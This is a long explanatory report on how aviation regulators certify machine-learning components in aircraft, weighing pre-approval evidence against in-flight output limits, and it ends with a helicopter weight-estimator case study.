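# Certification and testing versus output limits for machine learning in aircraft

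## How aircraft systems are approved and what machine learning changes

In civil aviation, certification is a regulator's finding, made before an aircraft design enters service, that the design meets the safety rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both agencies built their methods around equipment that engineers design from written requirements. For a machine-learning component, by contrast, engineers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples.

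Manufacturers want machine learning components mostly for jobs that hand-written software does badly, such as interpreting camera images. The rules for these components are still being developed. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving toward requirements specific to each aviation domain. Designers can gather evidence before approval that a component works, or they can surround it with an output limit, which is any mechanism that blocks, caps or replaces its output while the aircraft is operating.

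### What the designer has to show

The central US rule on systems in large passenger airplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. The designer must show that a system performs its intended function in the conditions the airplane will meet, and that the more harm a failure would do, the less likely it is. The FAA's advisory circular on that rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures into five classes. The last column of the table gives the design assurance level that normally goes with each class.

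| Failure class | Typical effect | Target per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³, for reference only | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
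| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The targets are averages. Engineers predict how many times a failure will occur over the lives of all airplanes of the type, then divide by the total hours those airplanes will fly. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. Across that fleet, a major failure at its maximum allowed rate would happen about 600 times, and a hazardous one about six times. The expected number for a catastrophic failure is 0.06, so it would probably never happen.

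According to *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, regulators arrived at the figure of 10⁻⁹ by taking a tolerable risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together and dividing it equally among them. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the divisor as about 100, the assumed number of failure conditions in a typical large aircraft that could each cause a fatal accident.

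The FAA counts meeting the numerical guidelines as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The design must also ensure that no single failure leads to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be.

### From failure class to design assurance level

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break. An engineer can use service records to estimate how often a pump seizes, then calculate how often two independent pumps will seize on the same flight. Software does not wear out. It fails because of mistakes already present in its requirements, design or code.

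Because nobody can exhaustively test a complex system, regulators also ask for development assurance, which is confidence gained from a disciplined, documented and checked development process. Engineers consider what would happen to the airplane if each of the system's functions stopped, or gave wrong results without anyone noticing, and assign each outcome a failure class. That class determines how much assurance regulators want, expressed as a design assurance level (DAL) from A, the strictest, to E. The level describes how rigorous the development work must be and is not a measured failure rate.

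The required level also depends on the kind of aircraft. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, its 2024 plan for machine learning in aircraft, says level D may be appropriate for a system that could cause loss of control on a small drone. On an airliner, such a system would normally need level A.

None of this depends on how engineers made the component, so the first half of the process applies to machine learning mostly unchanged. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) assessed the hazards of a neural network that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft computer by their electrical behaviour. The devices in their trial were coloured LEDs. Mistaking one colour for another has no safety effect. Reporting a healthy LED as broken is minor, because it only brings maintenance forward, while reporting a broken one as healthy is major. Treating some other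 device as an LED and sending it power could start a fire, which is catastrophic. The classifier's mistakes therefore fell into four failure classes, depending on what it got wrong and what the aircraft did next.

Four industry standards cover most of the work. ARP4754 guides the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how engineers divide functions among systems and assign DALs. ARP4761 sets out safety assessment methods, such as hazard assessments and fault trees. DO-178C covers software, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes its contents as objectives, activities that meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. DO-254 is the equivalent for electronic hardware. A manufacturer may propose other methods, but the regulator already recognises these.

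### One requirement, from aircraft to test

These standards share a reliance on traceability, the ability to follow each requirement down to what implements it and back. A hypothetical example is a conventional guidance system that steers an airplane toward the runway along a radio beam.

1. Aircraft: the airplane must not give its pilots misleading steering guidance on final approach.
2. System: when the radio signal becomes invalid, the guidance system must remove the steering cue from the display within one second.
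3. Software: the program samples the signal every 50 milliseconds, and after ten invalid samples in a row it must withdraw the cue. That uses half a second and leaves the other half for the display.
4. Code: a counter, a comparison with ten, and a reset whenever a valid sample arrives.
5. Test: the tester feeds in nine invalid samples and checks that the cue stays, then a tenth and checks that it goes.

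An auditor can trace the chain from either end. The code's comparison of the counter with ten traces back to the half second, then to the one-second limit, and then to the danger of misleading guidance. A line of code that traces back to no requirement may be doing something nobody intended. Testing then moves up through the same levels, from the software to the whole system to the airplane.

Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls a requirement this precise an actionable specification. It can be written using ψ for the conditions at the start and φ for what the system must achieve. The program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true. An exact φ also tells the tester what counts as wrong behaviour. For the most critical software, DO-178C also requires a check that the tests make every decision in the code, and every condition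 within each decision, take each of its possible outcomes, so that every branch has run before the software enters service.

### Where the chain breaks

If a camera and a neural network replace the radio receiver, the aircraft requirement stays the same. The system requirement needs rewording, perhaps to "report the airplane's sideways distance from the runway centreline, correct to within two metres", but engineers can still derive it from the aircraft requirement.

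A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the values of its multipliers, called weights, and there may be thousands of them or many more. The FAA roadmap says the usual approach fails here because the designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the learned algorithm, which is itself the lowest level of requirement. The number ten in the radio example had a reason, but the only explanation for a particular weight being 0.37 is that the training procedure arrived at that value.

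Putting a finished network onto an aircraft computer is ordinary software and hardware work, and an auditor can trace the code to the network's mathematical definition. This establishes that the airplane is running the network the engineers trained. The remaining gap is in establishing that the network is good at finding runways.

The missing link also weakens other parts of the process that depend on it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that the usual measure of test coverage no longer distinguishes good tests from bad ones. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%. Failure analysis is also less effective, because it starts from a list of the ways a component can go wrong, and engineers may have no way to draw up that list for a network.

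Deciding whether a test has passed is also harder. Goodloe gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of birds. Its developers may have gigabytes of examples, but nobody can write a specification of a hummingbird. The same is true of a runway seen through a camera. Developers hold back some labelled images and test the network on those. The results support a statistical argument about similar images but provide little evidence about anything else.

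Some properties of a network do have exact specifications. The best known is local robustness, which for a classifier N and a particular input x₀ reads

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \delta \ \Rightarrow\ N(x) = N(x_0)$$

This means that no change to the input smaller than δ alters the answer. Automated tools can sometimes prove this, though Goodloe notes that they struggle with large networks. The property also does not guarantee that the answer is correct, since a network can mistake a taxiway for a runway and still give the same wrong answer after any change smaller than δ.

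How much the break matters depends on what the system does. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, built a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. Engineers already knew how to compute the right answer, the pilot could ignore the advice, and the function was rated DAL D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show that it met the rules. Perception is harder because no conventional method exists to supply the right answers.

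SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written jointly with the European standards body EUROCAE, examined the gap between existing standards and machine learning. The two organisations have since been drafting a standard to fill it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives the end of December 2026. The draft described in the slides went no higher than DAL C. EASA has said that it will not at first accept machine learning in items at level A or B, the levels normally assigned where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

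### Learned models and the conditions they are for

Almost all of this work concerns learned models, which engineers train before approval and then freeze. The FAA distinguishes them from learning models, which keep changing in service. A learned model is a fixed object that the regulator can examine. The manufacturer may collect data in flight and train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it replaces the old one. A learning model has no final version to approve, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA gave that problem a lower priority in 2024 and expected it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years.

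Operating conditions can change even when a model is frozen, so its designers have to state the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. This range is called the operational design domain (ODD), and EASA lists it among the new concepts that data-driven AI requires. For the runway camera, the ODD might cover runway width and markings, light, visibility, the distance and angle of approach, and the state of the lens.

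The ODD partly takes the place of the detailed requirements written for ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe meetings with industry in which the FAA defined a model's intended behaviour as its output for inputs inside the ODD, and its unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside it. This boundary can be hard to apply even when it is clearly worded. "Light snow on the runway" is a clear phrase, but it does not specify a definite set of images, and the network receives only images. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) names this as a key remaining challenge: tracing from the conditions the whole system will face, to the ODD of the learned component, to the network inside it.

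### Evidence or limits: the runway camera

Suppose an airline wants the camera function to guide its airplanes down the last few miles to runways that have no radio beam. An error close to the ground could destroy the airplane, so the function falls in the part of the scale that the new standard does not yet cover.

The manufacturer could try to gather enough evidence to trust the network. Its engineers would write down the ODD, collect images from across it, train the network on some and test it on others, measure how often and by how much the reported position is wrong, and document all of this well enough for the regulator to check. If the evidence is good enough, the network's output goes to the autopilot.

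The manufacturer could instead limit what the network can make the aircraft do. A simple conventional function can calculate roughly where the runway is from satellite navigation and a stored chart. It could cap the bank angle the network can command, and it could take over and climb away if the airplane left a corridor around the charted path. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Programmers could trace every line of that function to a requirement, as they could with the counter that stops at ten.

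Software can check the corridor because it has an exact specification. Goodloe similarly says that software can check in flight whether an aircraft has stayed inside a defined boundary, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised what is in a picture. The limit would catch a network that steered toward the wrong side of the airfield. It would catch one that lined up on a taxiway beside the runway only if the corridor were narrow enough, and a narrower corridor also breaks off more approaches that were going well. A manufacturer can both limit the network's output and gather evidence that the network works. US and European guidance relies mainly on the evidence and allows in-flight monitors in addition to it, but not in place of it.

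## Why regulators ask for evidence before approval

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is the fullest statement of the regulators' case. An advisory committee had asked for a roadmap in 2022 because companies that wanted to put machine learning on aircraft could not tell what evidence the FAA would accept. The agency then met with manufacturers, who mostly wanted machine learning for complex calculations and image processing. Each company was negotiating its own safety method with the FAA. This left room for new ideas, but companies could not predict which methods would pass, and the FAA saw that uncertainty as a barrier to bringing products to market.

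The FAA uses the term "safety assurance" for everything that helps justify the claim that a system's risks are acceptable. This could include a monitor that checks the machine learning component in flight, but the FAA relies mostly on work done before approval. Several of its reasons have little to do with machine learning itself.

### Keeping what has worked

The FAA credits aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and managing risks once aircraft are in service. It wants machine learning to fit into that system, with designers using existing requirements and methods except where those prove inadequate.

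The rules state the result a designer must achieve and leave the choice of technology open. The FAA applied them when software first entered aircraft designs, and it expects them to be adequate for learned models. But it lacks an agreed way for a designer to show that a learned model complies. Trung Pham, the agency's chief adviser on machine learning, made the same argument in an online seminar in August 2024. According to RTCA's *Webinar Taps FAA Chief Scientist for Perspective on Assuring Safety of AI/ML* (2024), Pham credited existing regulations and standards such as DO-178C with supporting the industry's good record.

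That record is better evidence for the general habits than for any particular technique. Engineers achieved it with components whose requirements they could trace, and the FAA accepts that its software and hardware guidance does not extend to learned ones. Its *Technical Discipline* page for machine learning states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Airlines have not flown large numbers of poorly understood components under trusted output limits, so nobody knows how the record of that approach would have compared.

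### The designer answers for the model

One of the roadmap's seven principles is to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, never as a human. The FAA's main concern here is responsibility. When a machine takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for the task moves to the company that designed the machine. That company has to state which responsibilities remain with people and which requirements the system must meet. People who talk about the system as a crew member may lose track of this division. The FAA says AI can do an autopilot's work but cannot be a copilot, and the agency avoids speaking of trust in AI.

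Pilots also need to know how their automation behaves when it fails, because a network fails differently from a human colleague. A tired copilot who was unsure which strip of tarmac was the runway might hesitate and say so, but a network can output a position over the taxiway as precisely as one over the runway, and the pilot cannot question it.

Accountability is a strong reason to gather evidence before approval, because a company can hardly vouch for a component it does not understand. It is a weaker reason to prefer evidence about the model over evidence about limits on its outputs, because a manufacturer could also take responsibility for a monitor and a backup function. But the FAA holds AI developers responsible for the performance of the AI itself, so the developer of a network with limited outputs would still have to show that the network works.

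Output limits also cannot prevent some failures. The FAA's example is a system that monitors pilots' health and, because of biased training data, works better for some ethnic groups than for others. If it fails to notice that a pilot is ill, it sends no command that a limit could block. The FAA expects the designer to show that such a system works for all pilots.

### Frozen models and small risks first

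Evidence gathered before approval is useful only if the model stays the same afterwards. At an industry panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described frozen models as "same input, same output every time". According to a glossary by The Air Current, an aviation news service, early certification work concentrates on these models, and the first version of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard will cover only those that learned from labelled examples.

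Repeatability means that what engineers learn about the model on the ground remains true in the air, but it does not make the model correct. A network that gives the wrong output for an image will repeat the error whenever it receives that image, and a camera in flight will rarely capture exactly the same image twice.

After approval, the FAA relies on its normal program for monitoring aircraft in service. It would use that program if, for example, airports changed their runway markings and the camera's operating conditions moved outside the range its designer had considered. Flight data can expose such weaknesses quickly, but fixing them takes longer because each new version of the model has to go through safety assurance, and airlines might keep flying with a known weakness in the meantime. The FAA wants methods that match the assurance work to the revision. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby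 Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the 2025 panel that regulators and industry still had to define a way of updating models without full recertification. Output limits have a practical advantage here, which the FAA does not discuss, because a function that calculates a safe corridor from a chart need not change when the network does.

The FAA also suggests starting where mistakes do little harm, with experimental aircraft, small drones, and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. It would move to more critical functions as it gains experience. Cost is part of the reason. If the agency demanded airliner-grade evidence from every early project, few companies would start one, and it would not gain the experience it needs to write rules for harder cases. The FAA does not claim to know yet which evidence will be enough, and it doubts that a single guideline could cover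 every application.

Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser was a project of this kind. Ford said that Collins chose it to test the approval process and worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company's submission covered the network's design and ODD, the data collection, the training procedure, and test results measured against the requirements. Collins and the FAA recorded their agreement in an issue paper, a document that settles how a particular project will meet the rules. The network had to meet the usual standard of assurance even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

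It is unclear how much this experience will help with harder cases. The target rate for catastrophic failures is a million times lower than the reference rate for minor ones, so an advisory function could perform well for years without showing that a similar network would meet the stricter target. The maker of a runway camera would also lack the conventional algorithm that gave Collins its correct answers. The main benefit may be that regulators will have learned what to ask for and how long the review takes. In 2024 the FAA thought that, with focused research, authorities might harmonise their methods for high-criticality learned models in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

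### What counts as evidence

Evidence before approval can consist of records of how engineers built a model or measurements of the finished model. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard leans toward the records. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this worries the FAA, which wants more attention to the model that will actually fly. In meetings with industry the agency has described six characteristics and said it expects applicants to write requirements for each. For a camera that measures an airplane's sideways distance from the runway centreline, they might look like this:

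- Precision: how closely the reported distance agrees with the true distance in the engineers' data.
- Behaviour: what the function reports inside its ODD and what it reports outside it.
- Expected error: a statistical measure of how wrong the function will be on new approaches.
- Level of confidence: a statistical figure for how good the calculated distance is.
- Sensitivity: how far the reported distance moves when the image changes slightly, perhaps because a cloud dims the light.
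- Data completeness: whether the images cover the whole range of valid inputs.

None of these requires explaining an individual weight. The FAA seems to be asking for measured performance to make up for the loss of traceability.

The agency and NASA are also exploring a more general scheme, the Overarching Properties, under which a designer argues that a system has three properties. Intent means that the written description of the system's behaviour matches what people need from it. Correctness means that the system behaves as described under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the system the description does not require causes no unacceptable harm. Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly from GE Aerospace, developed a version of the scheme for machine-learning systems in a report for the FAA.

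The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can test a runway camera against a list of things it should do, but to show innocuity they must rule out harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to list. The case for relying on evidence before approval is probably weakest here. The roadmap's research plans include a catalogue of unexpected behaviour in learned models so that designers can allow for it, but this will help mainly with kinds of failure that somebody has already seen.

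### Three questions about runtime assurance

An output limit is attractive for exactly this problem, because it can block a harmful command whatever caused it. The FAA describes runtime assurance as continuously checking a system's output and holding it below a preset threshold. Engineers developed the idea to keep integrated systems stable, and the agency thinks it may extend to learned models. It lists three questions for researchers to answer:

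1. "Was the evaluation model designed correctly?" The evaluation model is whatever the monitor uses to judge if the output is safe.
2. If the backup function can guarantee safe performance, why is it the backup and not the primary system?
3. How confident can anyone be that the backup function really does guarantee it?

In the runway example, the monitor compares the network's guidance with a charted path and a satellite position. If the chart puts the runway in the wrong place, or someone is jamming the satellite signal, the monitor may pass bad guidance or reject good guidance. At a joint conference in June, the FAA and EASA said they would coordinate more closely on risks including interference with satellite navigation (FAA, 2026).

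A backup function can guarantee safety while providing much less service, which is a fairly good reason not to make it the primary system. For example, a function that climbs away from the ground whenever it takes control is a useful backup, but an airplane that used it as the primary system would never land. Durand gave a similar account at the 2025 panel, saying that learned components must operate within guardrails, so that when a model fails the aircraft alerts the pilot and "falls back to a safe mode". This assumes that the aircraft can detect the failure, which depends on whether the monitor's own model is right.

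The FAA's question about "correct/safe performance" combines two questions that the rules treat separately. The rules require that a system perform its intended function and that its failures have acceptable effects. An output limit mostly helps with failures. A backup that always climbs away is safe, but it does not guide the airplane to the runway. A camera system that abandoned nine approaches out of ten might never hurt anyone, but its manufacturer could not claim that it guided airplanes to runways. Even with an output limit, the manufacturer would need evidence about the network to show that the system performs that function.

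Reduced service is not always safe. Abandoning a landing and climbing away is safe if the airplane has enough height, power and fuel, but it is less safe after a third attempt with the tanks nearly empty. Some functions cannot be stopped without causing harm. Designers therefore have to argue separately for each function that reduced service is safe.

The question about confidence in the backup is easier to weigh with a simple calculation. Let U be the event that the network gives unsafe guidance during an approach, and T the event that the monitor trips. If a monitor that trips too late counts as having missed the problem, the chance of harm from this system is at most

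$$P(U)\,P(\text{monitor misses}\mid U) + P(T)\,P(\text{backup fails}\mid T)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the network gives unsafe guidance on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such case in 100. Suppose also that the monitor switches to the backup on one approach in 200, including false alarms, and that the backup then fails one time in 100,000. Unsafe approaches would total about one in 100,000, compared with one in 1,000 without the limit. Almost all the remaining risk comes from cases the monitor misses. Reducing either the monitor's miss rate or the network's error rate tenfold would cut the total nearly tenfold.

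Adding an output limit means the manufacturer needs evidence about the network, the monitor and the backup. This can still be worthwhile if evidence about the monitor and backup is much easier to get, as it may be when they are conventional software. The FAA left this question open in 2024, writing that it would need manufacturers' full cooperation even to learn enough about their runtime assurance systems.

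### How firm the preference is

The UK's Military Aviation Authority explains in more detail how evidence and limits relate to each other in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a notice dated 10 October 2025. The notice covers AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. It is guidance for military aircraft and does not bind civil manufacturers, but the Authority reviewed guidance from the UK's civil regulator and from foreign aviation regulators while preparing it.

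The Authority writes that testing a component in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and "is no substitute for appropriate development assurance". It makes the same point about complex conventional software and electronics. Even a small greyscale input image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Most of those would look like static, but the recognisable runways among them would still be far too many to test.

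The Authority therefore concludes that designers should acknowledge that anomalous behaviour is possible and mitigate it. It recommends that early projects use fixed models within a defined ODD, and it suggests monitors "developed using traditional techniques to bound the overall system behaviour". It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution to the requirements and verification problems "without architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the design of the surrounding system. For some uncrewed aircraft, it mentions safety nets, manual overrides and kill switches as possible responses where assurance falls short. So the Authority insists on development assurance but doubts that it is enough by itself for AI at present.

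Under the notice, an output limit could reduce the evidence a designer needs. The Authority wants designers to make the AI less critical as far as practicable. Under existing aviation practice, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower design assurance level if an independent component would also have to fail before an accident. A monitor might therefore reduce the rigour the network needs but would not remove it, and the Authority still asks for performance targets, with confidence in them that matches the risk. Where AI replaces software or human decisions, the designer may be able to argue that the new system performs at least as well overall. European policy appears stricter on one point. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction simply because a learned component is part of a larger system.

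Regulators may thus accept an output limit as protection against problems the evidence missed, and perhaps as a reason to ask for somewhat less evidence, but not as a substitute for assessing the model before it is installed.

### What manufacturers and the UK civil regulator want

In *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for US aerospace companies, asks regulators to judge AI by its role in the overall system "rather than by regulating the model itself". It also argues that AI should face no higher safety requirements than conventional technology with the same risk.

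Much of this matches current practice, since regulators set the assurance level by the harm a failure would cause, regardless of the technology. The association also agrees with the FAA about starting with low-risk uses, distinguishing models that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, and relying on industry standards.

The disagreement appears when someone has to show that a system is safe enough. A learned model lacks traceable requirements, so its designer has to offer other evidence, such as measurements of the six characteristics, and this places a requirement on the model itself. Manufacturers could fairly call that an extra burden, and the FAA could fairly reply that it is asking for the same level of safety and that there is no other way to show it. The association expects current certification methods to be largely suitable for learned models, while the FAA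 thinks traditional design assurance will not be enough. The association's members would have to pay for any additional evidence, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

The association stops short of accepting a strong output limit in place of knowledge of the model, as a regulator that looked only at the system's role might. Its principles do not mention monitors or backups. It also says bias is outside an aviation regulator's remit. The FAA agrees when bias is a social question, but not when bias makes a safety function work badly for some pilots.

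The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has committed itself to less, and its framework does not choose between development evidence and output limits. In *CAA’s Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (2024), it adopts a principles-based approach, in line with the British government's wish to avoid stifling innovation, and promises governance in proportion to the risk. It expects traditional regulation to need adapting or supplementing for AI, whose decisions can be hard to explain. It leaves the rules on aircraft and other aerospace uses to a separate strategy, which it expects to "draw heavily" on standards from bodies such as SAE International and EUROCAE. British policy on airborne machine learning will therefore depend a good deal on what those bodies agree. In 2024 the CAA thought complex uses of AI in aerospace were still some years away, and it did not appear to be in a hurry.

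### What became of the FAA's plans

The FAA attached dates to several parts of its roadmap. These were the ones most relevant to airborne machine learning:

| Planned output | Purpose | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss approval early | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | List the issues an applicant and the FAA should start from | Draft in late 2024 |
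| Certification position papers | Turn lessons from several projects into stable policy for particular uses | Early 2026 |
| Runtime assurance research | Test whether a "digital twin" can monitor AI in operation | Late 2025 |
| Advisory circulars | Give lasting guidance, harmonised with other authorities | None set |

The FAA meant to use the three kinds of policy document to move from private negotiation toward common rules. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft certification policy on 28 September 2026. The page lists only open consultations, so the FAA may have issued some of these documents earlier, or may still be writing them. The FAA planned to base each position paper on several issue papers about similar uses, so the position papers also depended on enough projects being finished.

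The scheduled research on runtime assurance did not cover all three questions. A study of digital twins could help establish whether a monitor's assessments are correct. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a component that receives the same inputs as the real one, so engineers can look for differences between them. The schedule included no project on whether a backup function can guarantee safety or how confident a regulator should be in that guarantee.

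Besides the work by Paul and colleagues on the Overarching Properties, the US transport department's library lists *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which evaluates methods for verifying and validating AI. It is dated June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024. How much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality remains an open question in this literature. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, by NASA researchers, proposes activities that could build confidence in a learned component but does not address that question.

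The FAA's senior officials have lately talked more about using AI than about approving it. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, reports that an FAA official listed safety data analysis, air traffic operations, rulemaking and certification among the agency's own uses. In November, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency was exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aviation technology (Daleo, *Bedford*, 2026). Using AI to review an application is different from approving AI inside an airplane. The June agreement with EASA is more relevant to approval. In it, the two agencies promised to harmonise their approval processes and speed up the safe introduction of automated flight-deck technology, though their announcement does not name AI.

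As of late 2026, the FAA's known method is still to agree with each applicant on the evidence, starting with frozen models in functions where failure would do little harm. A standard that could replace some of this negotiation is late, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. Its first version will not cover functions as critical as the runway camera, so the camera's manufacturer would have to propose its own evidence, including for any monitor and backup, and persuade the FAA to accept it. Collins took more than a year to do this for a system that gives altitude advice, which pilots can ignore.

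## How a machine-learning component is developed and tested for approval

The FAA has been agreeing with each applicant on what evidence is required, while EASA began by writing down what it would expect from all applicants. Its main document is a 283-page concept paper on machine learning, the second issue of which came out in March 2024. The paper covers two of EASA's three levels of AI, Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which can act by themselves while a person oversees them. EASA says the paper is not yet definitive guidance, but it can apply the paper's objectives to a particular aircraft project, so manufacturers already have a reason to follow them.

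The objectives centre on learning assurance, which adapts development assurance to components that learn from data. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's definition requires the applicant to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The applicant must also show that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

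### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the airplane. Machine learning adds a second V, making a W. In the first V, engineers state what the component must do, collect data, train a model and verify it on development computers. In the second, they put the model on aircraft hardware and verify it again. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983, also uses the W.

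Both texts treat the model and the data processing around it as a single component. For the runway camera, that would include the steps that crop and shrink each picture before the network receives it. A cropping mistake could make a good network useless, so the engineers have to verify the processing and the network together.

### Requirements and data

Development starts with an ordinary safety assessment, which sets the component's DAL. Engineers then write the component's requirements and define its ODD. Nobody can list the right output for every possible image, so many of the requirements are statistical. For the runway camera, one requirement might be that the average error in sideways distance must stay below half a metre across the ODD.

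The evidence from this step is the requirements, the ODD and a review of both against what the airplane needs. The review should catch missing or wrong requirements. If the ODD covers only daylight and the airline plans to land at dusk, the engineers could do every later step correctly and still deliver an unsuitable component.

EASA next wants applicants to set quality requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and to check the data against them. Engineers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they hold back. Their records should let an auditor trace any version of the model to the raw data behind it.

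These checks should catch wrong labels, gaps and overlaps. Overlaps are easy to create by accident because consecutive frames from one landing are almost identical. If engineers put one in the training set and the next in the test set, the test mostly measures what the network has memorized. Gaps are harder to rule out. An ODD with five light levels, four kinds of weather, ten distances and six runway widths has 1,200 combinations, and a data set that covers all of them may still lack a condition outside those four categories, such as a dirty lens.

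### Training and the first verification

Engineers train the model on the ground and then freeze it. They record the data, settings and software they used so that they can investigate any odd behavior later. An applicant who wants credit for the training process itself must also qualify the training tools, which means showing that they are dependable enough for that purpose. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. The FAA's position is fairly similar.

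The engineers then measure the frozen model's performance on data it has not seen. This should expose a model that has memorised its training examples. EASA also asks for evidence of three less familiar properties:

- Generalisation is the ability to perform well on new inputs from the ODD. EASA wants a numerical bound on it, which limits how much worse the model could do in service than in testing. Any such bound assumes that the test data resemble what the aircraft will meet.
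- Robustness is the ability to cope with small changes, noise and adverse conditions. Applicants can combine difficult test cases with mathematical guarantees like the one for local robustness.
- Development explainability means that engineers and regulators can understand how the model reaches its results. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. It might reveal that a network locates the runway from a row of hangars beside it, which would work only at that airport.

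EASA's objectives are hard to meet, so the agency managed a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of complying. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice announcing the final report, says that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on it for two years with EU funding. They studied how complete and representative data is, how well models generalise, and how robust they are.

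### Moving the model onto the aircraft

At this point the model exists inside a training program on a powerful computer. The aircraft's processor may be slower and store numbers differently. Computers also round their results, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a network performs a great many additions.

Engineers therefore write an exact description of the model, including its operations and how they fit together, and program the aircraft computer from that. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, offer a way to decide how faithful the copy has to be. Let $R$ be the largest error the requirement allows, $E$ the trained model's largest error on the test data, and $D$ the largest difference between the outputs of the trained model and the copy on the same data. The copy's error can be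 no more than $E + D$, so it meets the requirement on those data if

$$E + D \le R$$

Suppose the runway camera is allowed an error of up to two metres, and the trained network's largest error in testing was 1.8 metres. The copy's output may then differ from the original's by up to 0.2 metres. If the engineers make the two outputs match exactly, they can reuse the results of the first verification without allowing for a difference.

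The evidence from the second V includes the model description, the usual DO-178C records and a comparison of the trained and implemented models' outputs. These should catch errors from rounding, compilers and mismatched image processing. Engineers have to compare the outputs after integrating the model into its software or system, because checks on the separate pieces cannot show that the integrated model behaves as it did in training. Testing then continues up to the complete airplane, as it would for conventional equipment.

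The second V can show that the airplane is running the model the engineers verified, but that model may still contain flaws they missed. The second V also may not reveal a bad ODD. If nobody thought of a condition, it is probably missing from the requirements, the training data and the test data, so the component can still pass every step.

### The helicopter weight estimator

Airbus Helicopters has worked through much of this process with a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff. The aircraft has no weight sensor, so operators add up pessimistic figures for the empty helicopter, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and help engineers decide when to retire mechanical parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) assumes that the component would need DAL C, the level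 usually required when a failure would be classed as major.

The network receives 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. No formula connects these to the weight, so the team wrote statistical requirements:

| Requirement | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum takeoff weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain | Above 80% | 84.9% |
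| Average error expected on new data, with 99% confidence | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Variation explained on new data, with 99% confidence | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| Aircraft computer's output identical to the trained model's on the test data | Every bit | 8 of 9 configurations |

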